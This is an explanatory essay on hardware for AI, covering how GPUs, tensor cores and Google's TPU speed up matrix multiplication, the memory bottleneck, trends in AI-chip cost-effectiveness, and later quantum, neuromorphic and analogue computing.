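These chips are graphics processors (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed to draw images for video games. A game repeats the same calculation for millions of pixels, so a GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units instead of a few fast cores. Around 2006, manufacturers began to let programmers use those units for other work. This is one reason Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, starts its GPU records in that year.

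### Sharing one instruction

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight and adds up the results. A computer that does this for many neurons and many sets of inputs is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The earlier shop calculation becomes a matrix multiplication when there are several orders and several price lists. Suppose one customer wants four of item 1 and one of item 2, and another wants two of item 1 and three of item 2. Shop A charges $2 for item 1 and $5 for item 2, and shop B charges $3 and $4. The first order costs $13 at shop A and $16 at shop B, and the second costs $19 and $18. Calculating these four totals takes eight multiplications.

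The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications but needs only 2n² numbers as input. If n is 1,000, a chip does a billion multiplications on two million numbers and uses each number 1,000 times. The million results don't depend on one another, so the chip can work on many of them at once.

An ordinary processor wastes most of the energy it uses on this work. According to Dally, a typical instruction on one such processor uses 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), of which adding two 16-bit numbers takes 0.03. The processor spends the rest on fetching the instruction, decoding it, deciding when to run it and finding its data. One remedy is to apply each instruction to several numbers at once. Recent Intel processors have instructions that work on 16 numbers of 32 bits each, as *Computing the sparse matrix vector product using block-based kernels without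 zero padding* explains.

Nvidia's GPUs apply each instruction to 32 sets of data. To multiply two matrices, a program divides the result into square tiles and gives each tile to a group of arithmetic units. The group copies the numbers it needs, a strip at a time, into a small memory on the chip, and each unit adds up the products for a few entries of the tile. If a tile measures 128 by 128, the group uses each fetched number 128 times.

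In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply two 4-by-4 matrices in one operation. The table uses Dally's energy figures, which are for an older manufacturing process. The 30-picojoule overhead is the energy used to fetch and decode the instruction and fetch its data.

| Operation | Multiply-adds | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead | Total per multiply-add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 31.5 pJ |
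| Four products added together | 4 | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 9 pJ |
| 4-by-4 matrix multiplication | 64 | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 2.2 pJ |

The arithmetic for each multiply-add takes about the same energy, but the same overhead is spread over 64 multiply-adds instead of one. Each therefore takes about a fourteenth as much energy in total, with the same transistors.

### Google's grid of multipliers

Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) also reads memory less often. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version, which Google had been using in its data centres since 2015. Its main part is a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 cells that each multiply and add. The chip loads one weight into each cell and leaves it there while the inputs flow past.

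A two-by-two grid can calculate the cost of the two orders. Each cell holds one price. Quantities enter on the left and move one cell to the right each clock cycle, while running totals move one cell down. Quantities of item 2 enter one cycle late so that each meets the correct running total.

| Cycle | Item 1, shop A ($2) | Item 1, shop B ($3) | Item 2, shop A ($5) | Item 2, shop B ($4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
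| 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 | | | |
| 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 8 + 1 × 5 = **13** | |
| 3 | | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 + 3 × 5 = **19** | 12 + 1 × 4 = **16** |
| 4 | | | | 6 + 3 × 4 = **18** |

The small grid reads each quantity from memory once and uses it twice, while the full-size grid uses it 256 times. Running totals pass down the grid without returning to memory. At 700 million cycles a second, the TPU's 65,536 cells can perform 92 trillion operations a second, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation.

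A single 12-byte instruction can keep the grid busy for hundreds or thousands of cycles. If it covers 200 sets of inputs, it starts 13 million multiply-adds. Control circuitry therefore takes up only 2 per cent of the chip's area. It takes up 30 per cent of an Intel processor core, according to John Hennessy of Stanford in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026).

### How much faster the first TPU was

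Google had considered specialised chips since 2006 but found that spare capacity on its ordinary servers could do the work almost for free. In 2013 it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double their computing power. Its engineers then designed, built and installed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months. The TPU only ran trained neural networks, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

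Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel server processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU on six applications that made up 95 per cent of this work at Google. They summarise the TPU as 15 to 30 times faster than the other chips, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt. On individual applications, it was between 1.2 and 71 times as fast as the Intel chip. The performance-per-watt figures exclude the power used by the server that each TPU plugs into. Including it reduces the advantage to 17 to 34 times over the Intel chip and 14 to 16 times over the GPU.

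Better transistors can't explain this lead, because the TPU and the GPU were both made on a 28-nanometre process and the Intel chip on a newer one. Part of the lead came from using 8-bit whole numbers, which take much less energy to multiply than the GPU's 32-bit numbers and are usually accurate enough for running a trained network.

Another part of the TPU's gain came from response deadlines. For one application, developers required 99 per cent of answers within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the GPU could process only small groups of requests, which kept it at 37 per cent of its top speed, while the TPU ran at 80 per cent. The deadline raised the TPU's speed advantage over the GPU from about 8 times to about 17 times. Google tested its own chip on its own programs, so these figures show what a company gains by building for a known job. A buyer with different programs could gain much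 less.

### Waiting for memory

The first TPU rarely came close to its peak. Jouppi and colleagues explain why with a simple rule:

speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched).

The TPU could fetch 34 billion one-byte weights a second from memory. An application that handled 200 inputs together used each weight in 200 multiply-adds, or 400 operations, so memory limited it to 13.6 trillion operations a second.

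| Type of network | Multiply-adds per byte | Limit set by memory (trillion operations a second) | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layered network | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Recurrent network, for sequences such as text | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Convolutional network, for grids such as images | 2,888 | 196 (above the chip's peak of 92) | 86 |

Memory limited the speed of four of the six applications. In the engineers' model, raising the clock rate barely sped up those four, while giving the TPU the same memory as the GPU roughly tripled its average speed.

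Later designs have much faster memory, but their arithmetic speed has improved more. By Hennessy's figures, peak speed rose 50-fold between the second and seventh generations of TPU, while memory bandwidth rose 12-fold. A program has to do about 310 operations on each byte it fetches to keep the seventh-generation chip fully busy, compared with 77 for the second.

Chatbots are especially hard to run efficiently, because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally uses all its weights for each. Dally lists Nvidia's H100 with a memory bandwidth of 3.4 trillion bytes a second and a peak of 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the chip would take about 21 milliseconds to read the weights but only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one user's next token. A single user therefore can't get more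 than about 49 tokens a second, however many multipliers the chip has. Serving about 290 users together would make the two times equal, because the chip could read the weights once for all of them. Backus described the same bottleneck between processor and memory in 1978, when both were much slower.

### Dally's thousandfold gain

Dally breaks down the thousandfold rise in the performance of Nvidia's chips into four factors. The last column of the table converts each factor into doublings, which can be added.

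| Source | Factor | What changed | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 8-bit numbers replaced 32-bit ones | 4.0 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | One instruction does a small matrix multiplication | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | From the 28-nanometre process to the 5-nanometre one | 1.3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | The chip skips half the weights, which are zero | 1.0 |

The factor of 16 for number formats is close to the ratio of the energy used. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules, and multiplying two 8-bit ones takes 0.2. Sparsity requires engineers to set two weights in every group of four to zero. The chip then skips those multiplications, but Nvidia still counts them in the 4,000 trillion.

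So the 2023 chip does not do the same work a thousand times as fast. A physicist whose simulation needs 32-bit numbers gains nothing from the first factor and probably nothing from the last. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, tracks AI chips in a fixed 16-bit format and finds growth of 36 per cent a year, or about 22-fold in ten years. His figure excludes the speed gained from tensor cores and shorter formats.

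The gains from shorter number formats will also end. Going from 32 bits to 8 took two halvings, and Nvidia has since made a third, to 4 bits. Two more would reach a single bit, the shortest format possible. *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a summary of a lecture Dally gave in Singapore, puts the total gain at 5,000-fold over twelve years and adds a new source, joining several pieces of silicon in one package. This makes a product faster mainly by using more silicon.

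### Transistors in disguise

Dally credits manufacturing with just 1.3 of the ten doublings. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about specialised chips. They used data on 2,613 processors to model what a chip should be able to do given its transistors, clock rate and power. They then divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement the model predicted. The result measures the contribution of better design, including better algorithms and software.

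| Task | Total improvement | Improvement from design |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining on dedicated chips, per square millimetre | 510 times | 1.7 times |
| Video decoding on dedicated chips | Up to 64 times | None in the fastest chips |
| Video games on GPUs | 13 to 16 times | 1.0 to 1.6 times |
| AlexNet (a neural network for images) on rewirable chips | About 24 times | Up to 6 times |

These figures compare specialised chips with other specialised chips. Moving from a general-purpose processor to a specialised one brought a much bigger gain, roughly a thousandfold for Bitcoin, but it can happen only once. Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrote for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, that "optimization gains are non-recurring." They found that neural networks were still benefiting from new ideas because the field was young, and expected the benefit to fade as the field matured.

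The two accounts differ mainly in how they count extra transistors. Dally's 2012 chip had about 7 billion transistors and ran at 0.73 GHz, while the H100 has 80 billion and runs at about 1.8 GHz. Multiplying the increases in transistor count and clock speed gives a factor of about 28, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff would credit largely to manufacturing. Dividing the thousandfold gain by 28 leaves a factor of about 36, and number formats and sparsity account for a factor of 32. By this rough calculation, complex instructions mostly let the chip use the new transistors without overheating. Neither the transistors nor the instructions would have achieved much alone, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. The H100 also draws 700 watts, about three times as much as the older chip.

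Smaller transistors help less when a program is waiting for memory. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates what would happen if engineers moved an AI chip from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one. Arithmetic would run 14.5 times faster, but memory bandwidth would stay the same because it depends on the memory chips. For a language model that spends 64 per cent of its time on arithmetic, 26 per cent on memory and 10 per cent on delays that improve about 2.6-fold, the calculation resembles Amdahl's law:

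speed-up = 1 / (0.64 / 14.5 + 0.26 / 1 + 0.10 / 2.6) ≈ 2.9.

Three generations of manufacturing would once have been expected to bring an eightfold gain. The article also argues that a better design on the old 12-nanometre process could outperform the H100, though its evidence comes from models and simulation rather than a finished chip.

### The room left in software

Software can waste as much as hardware does. Yan Gu's course *Algorithm Engineering* uses the MIT computer scientist Charles Leiserson's example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. A program written as three simple loops in Python took 21,042 seconds, or almost six hours. The multiplication requires 137 billion operations, and the machine could in theory perform 836 billion a second, so it could have finished in about a sixth of a second. The program was therefore about 128,000 times slower than the hardware allowed.

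The computer had 18 cores, each able to do 16 operations per cycle, so a program that uses one core for one operation at a time loses a factor of 288 in speed. The remaining factor of about 440 is the number of cycles Python took per operation, mostly to interpret the program and look up its data. Tensor cores reduce the same kind of overhead in hardware.

The example overstates what most users could gain. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) warns that Python loops are so unsuited to this job that they give "very exaggerated results". People who multiply large matrices normally call a library that specialists have already tuned. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a test in which plain loops took over two minutes and such a library took 40 milliseconds. Any Python programmer can get this speedup of more than 3,000 times by changing one line.

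In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues (2020) expect most future gains in speed to come from software, algorithms and chip design, but describe those gains as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". Once a program runs near the hardware's limit, the same methods cannot make it another thousand times faster. Under Moore's law, a program's owner could wait two years and run the same code on a faster computer.

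### What a dollar of AI chips buys

For forecasting, the price of all this speed matters more than its source. Epoch AI has estimated how much performance buyers got for each dollar they spent on AI chips in every quarter from 2023 to 2025. For the chips sold in a quarter, it calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold).

It defines a chip's performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and doubling the speed therefore counts as no improvement. By this measure, Dally's thousandfold gain would be only 250-fold.

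Epoch's fitted trend shows performance per dollar growing 49 per cent a year after inflation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. But until mid-2024 it rose only 6 per cent a year, because most spending went on the H100 and its close relative, the H200, whose price fell slowly. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which took almost 80 per cent of spending by the end of 2025.

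Twelve quarters with one big jump in them are a weak basis for a trend. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives an improvement of about 40 per cent a year. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 is 37 times more cost-effective than the P100 of 2016, which also implies a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's older study of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 found a slower doubling, every 2.46 years, but it counted 32-bit operations and included ordinary gaming cards.

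Epoch uses the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, which few programs reach. The first TPU achieved from 3 to 93 per cent of its peak, depending on the application. If memory keeps improving more slowly than arithmetic, the performance customers get per dollar will rise more slowly than Epoch's series.

Epoch measures price differently for different companies' chips. For Nvidia's, it uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Google and Amazon did not sell their chips during the period, so for theirs it uses what the companies paid their manufacturing partners. Google's TPU v6e appears to give 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but part of the difference is Nvidia's profit, and a customer who rents a TPU pays Google a margin too.

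### A new organisation for classical computers

In their 2018 Turing Award lecture, Hennessy and his co-author David Patterson announced "a new golden age for computer architecture". They argued that general-purpose processors had almost stopped improving and that designers would have to build processors for particular fields instead. Patterson had a stake in the idea because he had worked on the first TPU. By January 2026 Hennessy was more cautious, writing in his slides that the first decade of these chips was almost over, with "easy gains largely harvested".

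*Systolic Array Data Flows for Efficient Matrix Multiplication in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) classifies GPUs as von Neumann machines and TPUs as a departure from that design. This fairly describes the TPU's grid, where most cells receive their data from a neighbour instead of from memory, but the grid is only one part of a computer that still runs a stored program. The first TPU had about a dozen instructions, which a server kept in its own memory and sent to the TPU one after another. Programmers wrote for it in the same language they used for GPUs. An ordinary processor could carry out every step on the same bits and get the same answers, but more slowly.

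Specialised processors therefore change how a computer is organised but not its model of computation. H. T. Kung and the same Charles Leiserson had already described one such organisation, the systolic array, in the late 1970s. Companies started building systolic arrays on a large scale once they had enough work of one kind to pay for the design and general-purpose chips no longer caught up with specialised ones within a few years.

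When a task takes exponential time, even a thousandfold speed-up only slightly increases the largest input a computer can handle. The new chips suited AI well because researchers had found a method that consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which takes polynomial time.

### AlexNet and the bitter lesson

That method had its breakthrough in 2012, at a competition in which programs labelled photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network now known as AlexNet. Programs could make five guesses for each picture, and AlexNet cut the error rate, the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong, from 26 per cent to 15.3 per cent, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff record. AlexNet learned its own visual features from 1.2 million labelled images, whereas its main rivals used features that researchers had designed by hand. Within a few years other deep networks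 had cut the error rate to 3.5 per cent.

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet for five or six days on two GeForce GTX 580 graphics cards, which had launched at about $500 each. According to slides from the programming conference C++Now (2025), the pair could perform about 3.2 trillion operations a second. That is roughly twice the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer in December 1997, though the supercomputer's speed was measured on higher-precision arithmetic. A researcher who had AlexNet's program and images in 1997 might have trained it in a couple of weeks, but only by taking over a machine that cost tens of millions of dollars. By 2012 a student could run the experiment on gaming hardware and repeat it with changes until it worked.

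Cheap hardware was one of several causes. Krizhevsky and his colleagues also used newer training techniques and images from ImageNet, a collection that researchers gathered from the web and released in 2009. The summary of Dally's Singapore lecture credits GPUs with supplying the missing spark for algorithms and data that had existed since the 1980s, but it is wrong about the age of the data.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general conclusion from such cases in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first but later holds back progress. In his account, general methods that can use more computation, especially search and learning, eventually overtake those programs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He attributed the pattern to the falling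 cost of computation, and said most researchers work as if the computing power available to them will stay the same.

Sutton's examples fit the history of AlexNet, but he picked fields in which general methods had already won. His essay does not show how to predict how much computation a new problem will need. Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson*, published the same month, that people still supply much of the intelligence. AlexNet belongs to a type of network whose designers built in the knowledge that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton accepts some built-in structure like this, so he and Brooks disagree partly over how much of it counts as human knowledge.

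Brooks also pointed out that Moore's law was slowing, which threatens the premise of Sutton's argument. So far, specialised chips have kept the cost of computation falling for AI, but mainly for matrix multiplication with low-precision numbers. Even an equally general learning method would have to run on hardware that is improving much more slowly if it relied on some other operation.

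## 2019 to 2026: quantum, brain-inspired, analogue and optical machines

GPUs and tensor processors are new arrangements of the classical computer, but researchers are also building four kinds of machine that depart from it further. Quantum computers work on qubits instead of bits. Neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, chips send signals as short pulses, as nerve cells do. Analogue memory chips do arithmetic with electric currents, and optical processors do it with light. As of late 2026, no AI company is known to have trained a leading model on any of these machines, and they are used to run trained models only in research projects and a few small devices.

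### A test that suits a quantum computer

Engineers make qubits from superconducting circuits (Google and IBM), trapped ions, which are electrically charged atoms (Quantinuum), or neutral atoms that lasers hold in place. Stray heat, light or vibration can disturb the amplitudes in any of these machines, so Shor's factoring algorithm is still far out of reach. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, estimates that breaking real codes requires a few thousand error-corrected qubits and billions of operations. Google's 2019 machine had 53 qubits and made an error in about one of every 170 two-qubit operations.

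Researchers needed an easier task to show that a quantum computer could beat a classical one at anything, and they settled on random circuit sampling. A classical program picks a random sequence of operations. The quantum computer runs the sequence many times, reading out a string of bits each time. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, so a correctly working machine produces each string with a particular frequency. A classical computer can calculate these frequencies, but every known exact method takes exponential time.

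Experimenters score the strings that appear by averaging the probabilities they should have had, multiplying by the number of possible strings and subtracting 1. Suppose a two-qubit circuit should give 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities of 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0. A perfect machine averages (2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 1/2 and scores 4 × 1/2 − 1 = 1. A machine that outputs uniformly random strings averages 1/4 and scores 0. If noise makes the output of half the runs uniformly random, the score is 0.5.

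Errors compound as the number of qubits grows. Google's machine misread each qubit about 4 per cent of the time, so it read all 53 correctly in only about 11 per cent of runs (0.96⁵³ ≈ 0.11). Together with errors in the operations, these misreadings reduced its score on the hardest circuits to about 0.002, still above the zero expected from random output.

### From 10,000 years to less than 200 seconds

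Google's machine produced its samples in 200 seconds, and the company estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers soon cut that estimate to two and a half days. They then did the task on groups of GPUs in days, hours and minutes, and finally produced better samples in less time than the quantum computer had taken.

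The classical running time fell by a factor of more than a billion in a few years. Chips improved far less, so nearly all of the gain came from better methods. The most successful method, tensor-network contraction, represents each operation as a small table of numbers and multiplies the tables together in an order that keeps the intermediate results small, so it never has to store all 2⁵³ amplitudes. Google's estimate of 10,000 years was for one particular method, and nobody had proved that a faster one was impossible.

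Other groups repeated the experiment with more qubits and fewer errors. The table is based on Hangleiter's account (USTC is the University of Science and Technology of China).

| Experiment | Qubits | Error per two-qubit operation | Error per reading | Simulated classically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 53 | 0.6% | 4% | Yes |
| USTC, 2021 | 56 | Similar | Similar | No, but within reach |
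| Google, 2024 | 70 | 0.4% | 1% | No |
| USTC, 2025 | 83 | 0.4% | 1% | No |
| Quantinuum, 2025 | 56 | 0.15% | 0.15% | No |
| Quantinuum, 2026 | 98 | Lower still | Lower still | No |

Hangleiter concludes that quantum computers have passed the test. Fewer than half of the colleagues he asked informally agreed, and he thinks many had heard about the rebuttal of the 2019 claim but not about the later experiments.

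Their doubts have some basis. The score depends on the ideal probabilities, which nobody can calculate for the hardest circuits, so experimenters estimate it from smaller or simpler ones. Later simulations confirmed Google's 2019 estimate. Noise is a more serious worry. *The NISQ Trap* (2026) points out that a general theorem about simulating noisy random circuits covers the kind of experiment Google announced in December 2024 with Willow, its 105-qubit chip. Google had claimed that a supercomputer would need 10²⁵ years for the task. But nobody has reproduced Willow's samples. Such theorems describe how running time grows with circuit size at a fixed error rate, and a polynomial-time method can still be impractically slow for a particular machine. Hangleiter argues that error rates have so far fallen fast enough as qubits were added to keep the task hard.

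Even if he is right, he calls the task "(nearly) useless".

### Echoes

In October 2025 Google announced Quantum Echoes, an experiment whose result is a number that a second quantum computer could check. The machine runs a circuit, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and then measures another qubit. Without the disturbance, the backward run would exactly undo the forward one, so the measurement shows how far the disturbance has spread. The hardest version ran this sequence twice and used 65 of Willow's qubits.

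According to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), each circuit in Google's Quantum Echoes experiment took 2.1 hours on the Willow chip and would take an estimated 3.2 years on the Frontier supercomputer, about 13,000 times as long. In *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*, Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026) tried a classical method that had been used to refute earlier claims. It failed even on circuits with 23 qubits, because the qubits become too strongly linked for it to compress their state. Most of these researchers work at Google and are defending their company's result, but *The NISQ Trap*, which is generally hostile to such claims, also lists Quantum Echoes as the one demonstration that neither a simulation nor a theorem has overturned. It adds that some classical shortcuts in Google's supplement complicate the claim.

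Google has used the simpler, single-echo version on small systems to help work out the shapes of molecules. Bermejo and colleagues accept that classical computers could probably reproduce that version even on 95 qubits, so the experiment with a practical use is not yet the one that outperforms a supercomputer.

### The IBM dispute of 2026

On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced that the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era" (IBM, 2026). Their experiment ran 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 qubits in about 15 minutes. It introduced a way to measure the quality of the output without simulating the hard circuit.

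The circuit consisted mostly of Clifford gates, quantum operations that a classical computer can simulate efficiently. IBM measured how accurately its machine ran the Clifford circuit. IBM then inserted 468 T gates, which make simulation hard, only at points where they would not disturb the error checks. The accuracy measured on the Clifford circuit therefore also applied to the circuit with T gates.

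Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, answered within weeks. Because the 70 qubits formed a line, Manabe and colleagues could start at one end and work along it instead of following all the qubits through time. This kept the largest table at 2³⁵ numbers. With 256 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, they calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 of IBM's published strings in 37 minutes. The experimenters then joined the qubits into a ring, which ruled out this method, and published a 64-qubit version with 314 T gates.

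In November Qiu and colleagues sampled the new version on a single server with eight GPUs.

| | IBM's machine | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,389 | 1,389 |
| Time | 870 seconds | 864 seconds |
| Fidelity (closeness to the ideal state), at least | 0.349 | 0.908 |

They explain the result by the placement of the T gates, which can only go where the error checks would miss a certain kind of error. Good checks leave few such places, especially early in the circuit, and only one of the 314 T gates came in the first 50 of the circuit's 73 layers. Late T gates add little to the computation needed for a simulation, so the checks that let IBM verify the output also made it easier to reproduce. Qiu and colleagues found counterexamples that keep this from being a general rule, and they expect better designs to avoid the problem.

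A larger machine would also be harder to simulate. For an earlier IBM circuit with 70 qubits and no T gates, their method needs 256 gibibytes of memory. At 80 qubits it would need 32 times as much and at 90 qubits 1,024 times, which is impractical for a cluster of GPUs. A rebuttal therefore settles the question only for one circuit. *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer* (Starr, 2026) reports that researchers at the company BlueQubit drew a million samples from 61 qubits of IBM's Nighthawk r2 processor. They estimated that a classical computer would need 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, or 110 years on Frontier, but this result is similarly limited because the estimate covers only the simulation method they considered.

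New test problems can look hard only because few people have tried them. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) says that IBM ran one well-known experiment on an arrangement of qubits that nobody had studied before, and researchers then simulated it on classical computers. The plan favours problems that specialists in classical simulation have worked on for years.

For practical tasks, a quantum computer's advantage depends on the structure of the problem. Factoring has a hidden repeating pattern, and a quantum computer can simulate molecules well because molecules follow quantum mechanics. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports a proof that exponential savings in the number of times a quantum computer must read its input require structure. Training a neural network on billions of documents has no known structure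 of this kind, and the quantum computer would still have to read the documents.

### Correcting errors

Useful quantum calculations need far lower error rates than any physical qubit has. In a classical memory, engineers can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy flips 1 per cent of the time, the vote is wrong only when two or more flip, which happens about 0.03 per cent of the time.

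Nobody can copy an unknown qubit, and reading one destroys its state. Engineers instead spread one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and use extra qubits to check whether groups of them still agree. The checks show where errors probably occurred without revealing the stored value, and a classical program called a decoder works out how to correct them. But the extra qubits make errors too. Adding more of them helps only if the physical error rate p is below a threshold, pₜ. In that case the logical error rate is proportional to

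(p / pₜ)^((d + 1) / 2),

where d, the code distance, is the smallest number of errors that can change the stored value unnoticed. Raising d by two divides the logical error rate by pₜ / p.

Google showed in December 2024 that its Willow chip was below the error-correction threshold. Each increase in code distance, from 3 to 5 to 7, cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.1, and the largest code, with 101 qubits, made an error in 0.14 per cent of error-checking rounds. A year later, a Chinese superconducting chip also reached distance 7 with falling errors, according to Geo News' *China challenges Google in quantum error correction with Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor* (2025). Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) describes a machine with 448 neutral atoms that also got below the threshold.

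The strongest result so far is from October 2026. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored one logical qubit for 20 rounds at a time on Quantinuum's 98-ion Helios machine.

| Code distance | Qubits, including checks | Runs | Failed runs | Errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
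| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

Errors fell by a factor of about 12 at each step. The last row is based on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be between 3 and 9 per million. Even 9 per million is far below the 772 per million that Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* gives for Willow in comparable tests.

How much each step reduces errors matters more than the record error rate. If both machines kept improving at their measured rates, reaching about two errors per trillion rounds would take 27 more steps from Willow's 2024 result and about 7,400 physical qubits per logical qubit. From Helios's result, it would take six more steps and about 540 physical qubits per logical qubit. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports Quantinuum's projection of about 30,000 physical qubits for 100 logical ones, roughly what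 this calculation gives if the check qubits are left out. These figures all assume that no rarer kind of error appears as error rates fall.

Trapped-ion machines are slow, however. Helios takes a few milliseconds for a round of checks, and Willow takes about a microsecond. If each operation took one round, a calculation of a billion operations would take about 17 minutes at Willow's speed and five weeks at three milliseconds a round.

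Storing quantum information is also easier than computing with it. Lavasani and colleagues measured about 70 errors per million two-qubit logical operations at distance 5, nearly twice the rate for storage at that distance, and Helios had too few qubits for them to test distance 7. They tested only Clifford gates, which a classical computer can simulate. Quantinuum (2026) expects that by 2029 it will have a machine that can run any quantum program with error correction.

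More transistors don't lower a qubit's physical error rate. Quantinuum reduced it partly by using laser pulses to push ions back when they slip out of the two states that store data. Chip manufacturing has no equivalent technique.

### Brain-inspired chips

A neuromorphic chip consists of many small circuits that behave like simplified nerve cells, each with its own memory. A circuit adds incoming pulses, called spikes, to a total that gradually leaks away. When the total passes a threshold, the circuit sends out a spike and resets. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the total halves at each clock tick. If a spike worth 6 arrives on each of three consecutive ticks, the total rises to 6, then 9 (3 + 6), then 10.5 (4.5 + 6), and the circuit fires.

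This saves energy when few inputs are active. If 20 of a circuit's 1,000 inputs fire, the chip fetches 20 weights and does 20 additions, while an ordinary neural network would do 1,000 multiplications. The saving disappears when most inputs are active. Neuromorphic chips therefore suit sensors whose readings rarely change, such as a camera on a hovering drone.

Most of these chips are digital, so they change only how the computer is organised, by removing the central stream of instructions. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) compares the chips' ratings with those of Nvidia's H100.

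| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Power | Trillion operations a second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's Loihi 2 | 33.9 | 2.26 W | 15 |
| SpiNNaker2 | 4.6 | 0.72 W | 6.4 |
| Nvidia's H100 | 3,958 | 700 W | 5.65 |

These are ratings for the chips alone, not measurements of a finished task. Leaving out the multiplications that the H100 skips would halve its figure. But by these ratings it would take 117 Loihi 2 chips to match one H100, and connecting them would use more energy.

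The advantage was smaller on a measured task. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model to Loihi 2. The model had 370 million weights, making it less than a thousandth the size of leading models. They reported preliminary results in which it ran at up to three times the speed and used half the energy of conventional language models on a small Nvidia GPU for portable devices. They found no loss of accuracy when they converted their model to the low-precision numbers that Loihi uses, but they tested this on a GPU.

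Software is the main obstacle. Backpropagation needs a small change in a weight to have a small effect, but in a spiking network such a change usually has no effect, and occasionally adds or removes a whole spike. Engineers use approximations to get round this, but Katti and colleagues report that these networks are still hard to train and program. Most neuromorphic chips run models trained on GPUs. Katti and colleagues don't expect data centres to install the chips beside GPUs soon, and see more promise in robots and sensors.

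### Arithmetic inside the memory

Analogue in-memory computing directly addresses the von Neumann bottleneck, because the cells that store the weights also do the multiplication. Each cell is a tiny resistor with an adjustable conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The current through a cell equals its conductance times the voltage across it, and the currents from cells that share an output wire add up.

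In the earlier shop example, shop A charged $2 and $5 for two items and shop B charged $3 and $4. An engineer can price an order for four of the first item and one of the second by setting four cells to conductances of 2, 5, 3 and 4 and applying voltages of 4 and 1. The wire for shop A then carries a current of 13 and the wire for shop B carries 16. The grid does all four multiplications and both additions at once, without fetching any prices.

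The answer is only as accurate as the values stored in the cells. If the cell that should be 5 drifts to 4.5, shop A's total becomes 12.5, and nothing in the circuit reveals the mistake. A digital circuit avoids this by restoring every voltage to a clear 0 or 1 at each step. Averaging four readings halves the random noise, but averaging does not correct a cell that holds the wrong value.

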